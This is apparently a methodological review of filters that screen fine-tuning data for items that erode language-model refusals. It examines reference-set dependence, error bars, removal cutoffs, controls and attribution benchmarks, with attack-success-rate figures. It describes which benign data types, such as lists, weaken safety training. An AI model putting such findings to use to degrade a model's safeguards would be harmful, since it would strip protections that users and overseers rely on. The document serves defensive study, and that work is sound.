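Selection tests don't always make a filter look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran both a selection test and a removal test on Alpaca, using Llama 3.1 and the same judge. Training on the 1,000 items LARF flagged gave an ASR of 38.25% on DirectHarm4, 12 points higher than training on random items. Using LARF to remove a fifth of a 10,000-item sample lowered ASR from 61.75% to 39.5%, a drop of more than 22 points. But they compared this with no filtering, not with random removal, so some of the drop could come from training on less data.

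(Their removal results for Dolly contain a copying error. All three figures for GradSafe are the same on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and the unfiltered figures for Qwen2.5 are the same as those for the gradient method on Llama 3. The Llama 3.1 figures have no such duplicates.)

### Why narrow references suit a selection test

A reference set that covers only one kind of damaging data can score perfectly on a selection test and still protect the model poorly. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 items contains 1,000 lists and 1,000 maths answers that weaken refusals equally, and the other 8,000 items are harmless. One filter's references resemble only the lists, and it ranks everything else at random. Another filter's references resemble both the lists and the maths answers.

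In a selection test on the top 1,000 items, both filters select 1,000 damaging items, so they score about equally well. The narrow filter might even score higher, since its 1,000 lists all push the model the same way. If each filter instead removes 2,000 items, the broad filter removes all the damaging data. The narrow filter removes the lists and then 1,000 of the remaining 9,000 items at random, which catches about 111 of the maths answers and leaves about 889 in the training data.

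A side experiment by He and colleagues suggests that this could happen in practice. References about illegal activities mostly picked out lists, while references about hate speech mostly picked out maths. Their strong result with illegal-activities references might therefore be partly due to a narrow set of references that happened to find one potent type of item. A removal test with both reference sets would settle the question, but no one has run it.

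### Error bars that hold the references fixed

The error bars reported by Reddy and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues cover variation across repeated training runs, but not the effect of switching to another equally reasonable source of references. The error bars in He and colleagues' test of refusal wording also omit this effect.

Write σ for the standard deviation of the ASR between training runs and τ for its standard deviation between reference sets. With n runs and one reference set, the standard error is

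√(τ² + σ²/n)

The published figures include only the second term. More training runs shrink that term but leave τ² as it is.

On Llama 3.2 1B, SafeTulu's standard error is 0.33 points, which makes the result look very precise. Its lead over the rerun of the two-sided method is 5.0 points, or 2.4 standard errors. If τ were 2 points for each method, the standard error of the lead would rise from 2.1 to 3.5 points, and the lead would be only 1.4 standard errors. Under the same assumption, the 9.3-point lead on Qwen would be 2.3 standard errors.

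The 2-point value is invented, because nobody has measured τ for a removal test. For SafeTulu, another random sample from SafeRLHF would probably change little, since the filter uses 43,469 answers, but replacing SafeRLHF with another collection could change much more. In Wang and colleagues' selection tests, switching between two public sources of unsafe answers changed the gap between the riskiest and safest data by 24 points on one model. The original gradient method uses ten references, which could produce a large τ even when they all come from one collection.

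SafeTulu succeeded on four models from three families, which shows that the filtered data helps more than one kind of model. But Reddy and colleagues made that data once, with one reference set and one reading model, so all four results share whatever luck was involved in the choice. These results can't show that the same procedure would do as well with other references.

Li and colleagues give no error bars for their removal tests. They describe the random baseline as an average of three runs, but its figures are probably from single runs. With 400 requests, the ASR from one run is always a multiple of 0.25%, whereas an average of three runs is a multiple of 0.25% only about a third of the time. All nine random-removal figures are multiples of 0.25%, and the chance of that with real averages is about 1 in 20,000. The 6-point gain on Magicoder is only about two standard errors, and the gains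 of about half a point on the other two datasets are far less than one, even if sampling error from the 400 requests is the only source of noise.

### A removal share that suits one method

A filter also needs a cutoff, and the best cutoff depends on how much damaging data its references help it find. Comparing two filters at the same cutoff can be unfair, because that cutoff may suit one of them better.

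Reddy and colleagues varied the share of Tulu 3 that they removed before training Llama 3.2 1B, both with their gradient filter and with their content grader. The table compares the results of the two methods under the GCG attack, with standard errors in brackets.

| Share removed | Content grader | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.00% (1.53) | 38.00% (1.53) |
| 5% | 36.33% (1.86) | 35.00% (1.53) |
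| 10% | 35.00% (1.53) | 33.67% (1.20) |
| 20% | 39.00% (1.58) | 30.33% (0.33) |
| 40% | 43.00% (2.52) | 39.00% (0.58) |

When each filter removes 20% of the data, as in the main results, the gradient filter leads the grader by 8.7 points. The lead falls to 4.7 points if each filter removes the share that suits it best, and to 1.3 points, less than one standard error, if both remove 5% or 10%. The gradient filter is still the better of the two, since it keeps finding damaging data after the grader has stopped finding any. But the main comparison uses the share that suits the gradient filter best, which is well above the best share for the grader.

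The 20% share doesn't look deliberately tuned. Shen and colleagues removed the same share in their work on SEAL, and Li and colleagues followed them. Reddy and colleagues present the sweep as a check on whether their results depend on that share, and they published the figures this criticism relies on.

They did not vary the share removed for the two-sided method of He and colleagues. If that method also does best when it removes less, its results at 20% understate how well it works. This is untested but plausible, since the method is designed to pick out a small number of potent items. They also ran the sweep on the same attack they used for the main results, so the lowest figure in each column is probably a little too good. With a standard error of about 1.5 points, the best of four equally good settings would look about 1.5 points better than it is.

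Chen and colleagues made every filter keep 90% of the answer tokens, as TOSS does. This setting suits DualSelect, which worked best in their tests when it kept between 80% and 90%. They report no such test for LARF, which removed 20% of the items in its original paper. A different cutoff might narrow LARF's gap of about 21 points to DualSelect, but is unlikely to close it.

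## How can one test whether a filter depends on its reference examples?

The direct test is to change only the reference examples, then compare the flagged sets and the models trained on the remaining data. Published studies of safety data filters don't report how much their results vary between independent draws of the reference set. Comparing flagged sets needs no training, so it makes sense to start there. If the sets are nearly identical, the models will be too, so there is no need to train them.

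### Score the same data with several reference sets

To test a filter that uses ten pairs of harmful answers and refusals, one can draw five separate sets of ten pairs from each of three harm categories, score the training data with each of the 15 sets, and flag the top 20% each time. One can then measure the overlap between every two flagged sets, as Chen and colleagues did for DualSelect's references. Two random 20% sets share 4% of the data and together cover 36%, so the overlap expected by chance is 4/36, or 0.11. For a flagged share f, it is f/(2 − f).

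Fifteen reference sets make 105 pairs, 30 within a category and 75 between categories. Overlap within a category shows how much the result depends on which examples happened to be drawn. If overlap between categories is clearly lower, the choice of category also matters.

The draws should have no examples in common, because shared examples raise the overlap. Pure-Bad is too small for this, since it has 100 pairs and the test needs 150. SafeRLHF is large enough, but someone would have to write refusals for the chosen requests.

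Testing extra draws of reference examples takes very little computation if the filter averages over its references. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) describes how LESS scores every training example against every reference example. Once those scores are stored, a training example's score for any draw is the average of its stored scores against the references in that draw.

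Rank correlation compares two whole rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A filter acts only on the top of the ranking, so the correlation can be high even when the flagged sets differ a lot. The table shows the share of flagged items that two reference sets would have in common if their scores followed bell curves with a given correlation.

| Correlation between scores | Shared, top 20% | Shared, top 100 of 52,000 |
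|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 82% |

The overlap should therefore be measured at the cutoff the filter uses, and preferably at several others. *REDE* (2026), a study of gene expression in cancer, measures the overlap between ranked lists of genes at cutoffs from the top 10 to the top 1,000. It also gives the overlap expected by chance, which is k²/N items for two random lists of k items out of N, or about 0.2 items for the top 100 of 52,000.

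The closest published measurement comes from choosing maths training data. *DeGMatch* (2026) had several methods pick 10,000 examples from a pool of 93,733, once for each of five maths benchmarks. The sets that LESS picked for different benchmarks had an average overlap of 0.64, which means they shared about 78% of their items. RDS+, a method based on activations, had an average overlap of 0.19, and chance would give 0.056. So changing the references altered RDS+'s selections much more than LESS's. The paper warns that low overlap isn't a sign of quality, and five maths benchmarks may need similar data.

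High overlap doesn't show that a selection is good either. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), selecting the 1,000 items with the highest influence scores from a mixture of GSM8K and Dolly gave only GSM8K items in all three seeds. Models trained on those items solved 26.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 38.9% after random selection.

Some filters, including that of Wang and colleagues, score data with a model from a trial training run, so their rankings can change between runs even with the same references. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) showed this with a small network that reads handwritten digits: the same image got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. They also found that LESS scores on Llama-3.1-8B varied considerably between three training seeds. Anyone testing such a filter should first repeat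 the scoring with one reference set and several trial runs, to avoid mistaking noise from training for an effect of the references.

### Retrain with several reference sets

Two reference sets can flag different items and still protect the model equally well. If a dataset has thousands of damaging lists, it may not matter which thousand the filter removes. To find out, one has to fine-tune models on the remaining data.

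Three categories, five draws and three training seeds require 45 runs. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *DATE-LM* that fine-tuning on about 10,000 conversations took roughly 4 GPU hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and 24 for an 8-billion-parameter one. At those rates, 45 runs would take 180 GPU hours with the smaller model and 1,080 with the larger, so it is sensible to begin with a small model.

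The table gives made-up ASR figures for one category.

| Reference draw | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 34% | 34% | 33% |
| B | 38% | 41% | 35% | 38% |
| C | 29% | 28% | 33% | 30% |
| D | 36% | 37% | 32% | 35% |
| E | 29% | 31% | 27% | 29% |

The variance between seeds, σ², is the average of the variances within the five rows:

σ² = (3 + 9 + 7 + 7 + 4) / 5 = 6

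The five row means have a variance of 13.5. Part of this is left over from the seeds, because each mean averages only three runs. Subtracting that part gives the variance between reference draws:

τ² = 13.5 − 6/3 = 11.5

The standard deviation is about 2.4 points between seeds and 3.4 between draws of reference examples. A paper that used only one draw, with three seeds, would report a standard error of about 1.4 points. Including the variation between draws, the standard error is √13.5, or about 3.7 points.

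For a fixed number of runs, extra draws reduce the standard error of the category's mean ASR more than extra seeds do. The 15 runs here give a standard error of 1.6 points, while 15 draws with one seed each would give 1.1. But some draws need at least two seeds to separate the variation between draws from the variation between seeds.

Five draws give only a rough estimate of τ. In this example, the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 10.5 points. Pooling three categories with similar spreads would narrow it to between 2.2 and 5.9, which is a good reason to do all 45 runs. Even then, two categories would have to differ by about 5 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

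Published comparisons often test the random baseline on several selections of data but the filter on only one. He and colleagues averaged their random baseline over five random selections, but all five runs of their own method used the same 100 flagged items. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, likewise chose new data for each of three random runs and ran every other method once. In both papers, the choice of data adds to the spread of results only for the random baseline.

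*A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) compared two kinds of training subset across several training seeds, then rebuilt the subsets independently and compared them again. One kind outperformed the other in all 12 paired runs with the rebuilt subsets.

In experiments by He and colleagues, repeatedly sampling a model's responses changed the results by only about 2% or less, far less than changing the fine-tuning seed did. They therefore had the model always choose its most likely next token. Doing the same when testing a filter would leave more compute for trying different draws of reference examples.

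### Leave out one kind of harm

Testing each of the 45 models on requests from all three categories, and reporting the ASR separately for each category, also gives a first look at whether protection carries over between harms. If the categories are fraud, hate speech and drugs, for example, the results show how well a filter built from fraud examples protects refusals of requests about drugs.

A fair test compares filters on the same requests, because models refuse some harmful requests more firmly than others regardless of the filter. For drug requests, the test is whether filtering with drug references gives a lower ASR than filtering with fraud references.

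Most developers would use references from many categories, so the more realistic version of the test leaves out one category and keeps the rest. It compares this set with one that includes the missing category and has the same total number of pairs. If the sizes differed, a worse result could just mean that the set was smaller. This version needs new training runs.

The test also needs enough requests in each category. With 100 requests and an ASR of 30%, sampling error alone is about 4.6 points, so a few hundred would be better.

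The references and test requests should come from different collections, since a shared source can make the filter look better than it is. Safety datasets often borrow from each other, so collections with different names may still overlap. A quick search for near-duplicates between the two sets can reveal this.

### Controls that use no harmful references

The random-removal baseline needs a new random choice of data for each run. Random choice can be hard to beat. Ivison and colleagues found that many of the selection methods they tested did no better than random choice when picking from millions of examples.

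A second useful baseline is to remove random examples of similar length to those the filter removes. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* used length-matched selection to show that length explained only part of its method's failure. Filters such as LARF tend to flag long answers, so the same control would show how much of their benefit comes from removing long text.

The most informative control is a filter with no harmful references. If it does as well as a filter that has them, the harmful references add little.

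Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, grouped Alpaca into 20 clusters by Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations. They fine-tuned the model on 100 random items from a cluster of list-style questions. They compared the resulting model with one fine-tuned on the 100 items whose activations were most similar to those of 100 harmful examples, and repeated the comparison on Dolly.

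| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca, harmfulness score | Dolly, harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items most similar to harmful references | 40.67% | 52.33% |
| 100 items from one cluster | 56.33% | 68.67% |

Clusters of similar items did more damage to safety on both datasets. Hsiung and colleagues conclude that a model overfits to such a cluster and loses some of its safety training. If so, any strong selection result may come partly from the flagged items resembling each other, regardless of the references.

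But the experiment still depended indirectly on references, because Hsiung and colleagues chose the list cluster after He and colleagues had used harmful references to find that lists do damage. Someone without that knowledge would have to choose among 20 clusters. A stricter control would fine-tune on 100 items from each cluster, or pick the cluster by a rule such as the highest internal similarity. The comparison filter was also one-sided, so a stronger comparison was possible. Finally, the experiment tested the effect of selecting examples, not of removing them.

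In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) select fine-tuning data using only the length of each item's gradient. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 Dolly items, a fifth of the dataset, chosen in three ways. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench.

| Items used for fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
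| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients closest to the median length | 5.8% | 4.9% |

They then fine-tuned models on four tasks in a row, keeping a fifth of the data. On Llama 3.1, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 27.8% with no selection, 17.2% with random selection and 5.0% with their method. Random selection alone achieved nearly half of the reduction, probably because the model trains on much less data. Most filters that use references remove only a fifth of the data, so a fair comparison would have to train models on the same amount of data for both kinds of filter.

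A filter that scales gradients to length 1 throws away this signal, which was useful here without any references.

The two kinds of filter also seem to flag different data. Bach and colleagues found that items with long gradients tend to be short-answer tasks, such as classification, whereas LARF flags long answers in the same dataset. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) suggests how both results could hold. It ranks items by self-influence, the score an item gets when it serves as its own reference. For a plain dot product, this is the squared length of the item's gradient. The raw score favoured short items, and models trained on them gave short answers that could do only limited harm. Adjusting the score for answer length selected data about three times as harmful as a random selection. A control based on gradient length should therefore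 include a version with this adjustment.

### What attribution benchmarks measure

Data attribution benchmarks don't yet test whether a safety filter depends on its reference examples. DATE-LM uses two reference datasets in its pre-training task, but its safety task gives every method the same fixed reference set. For this task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and tested how well each method found them, with 10 or 30 other examples from the same unsafe dataset as references. They scored the rankings by AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which is 1 if all the unsafe examples come first and about 0.01 or less here for a random order.

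One side experiment, on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, did change the references. When the reference answers were the dataset's own, five gradient-based methods scored at least 0.999 on hidden items from JailbreakBench. When the reference answers were unsafe responses from a model, they scored 0.007 or less, no better than chance. On XSTest, the same change lowered the scores from a range of 0.483 to 0.724 down to 0.006.

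This comes closest to comparing two writers' answers to the same harmful requests. Jiao and colleagues blame noisy gradients, which is plausible because a model's own responses tend to have small gradients. But the dataset's answers also have the advantage of sharing a source and a style with the hidden items. The near-perfect scores may partly show that the methods can recognise JailbreakBench. The hidden items are also openly unsafe, so the results may not carry over to harmless-looking data.

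A useful test would also copy the benchmark's other variation, in which Jiao and colleagues added between 66 and 121 safe examples, such as refusals of harmful requests, to the harmless data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score fell from 0.989 to 0.585 for the activation method and from 0.627 to 0.372 for LESS. The score for WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. None of the attribution methods subtracted safe references, so this setup would be a good way to test how much doing so helps.

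Their retraining results show why it matters to repeat the fine-tuning. They removed the 30 items that each method ranked highest and fine-tuned again, with GPT-4o as judge. For Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench, the attack success rate (ASR) was 60% with all the unsafe items included and 74% after the activation method removed its top 30, even though that method had identified the unsafe items almost perfectly. Noise between training runs is a likely explanation, because the five runs behind each figure repeated only the response generation, not the fine-tuning.

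The test prompts may also have been the reference prompts. Every ASR figure is consistent with five answers to each of 30, 10 or 30 prompts, which are the sizes of the three reference sets.

### What a paper should report about its references

- The reference examples themselves, or a way to get them. He and colleagues planned to publish part of their harmful set and share the rest on request.
- The source of the requests, the author of each kind of answer, and the average answer length for harmful and safe references.
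- The number of pairs in each harm category, and how the researchers chose them.
- The number of reference sets they tried, including any they dropped.
- The overlap between flagged sets from independent draws, next to the chance level at the same cutoff.
- The spread in ASR between reference draws, separately from the spread between training seeds.
- The ASR for each harm category, marking the ones that the references leave out.
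- Any source that the references share with the test requests or the training data.
- The references used for each rival filter.
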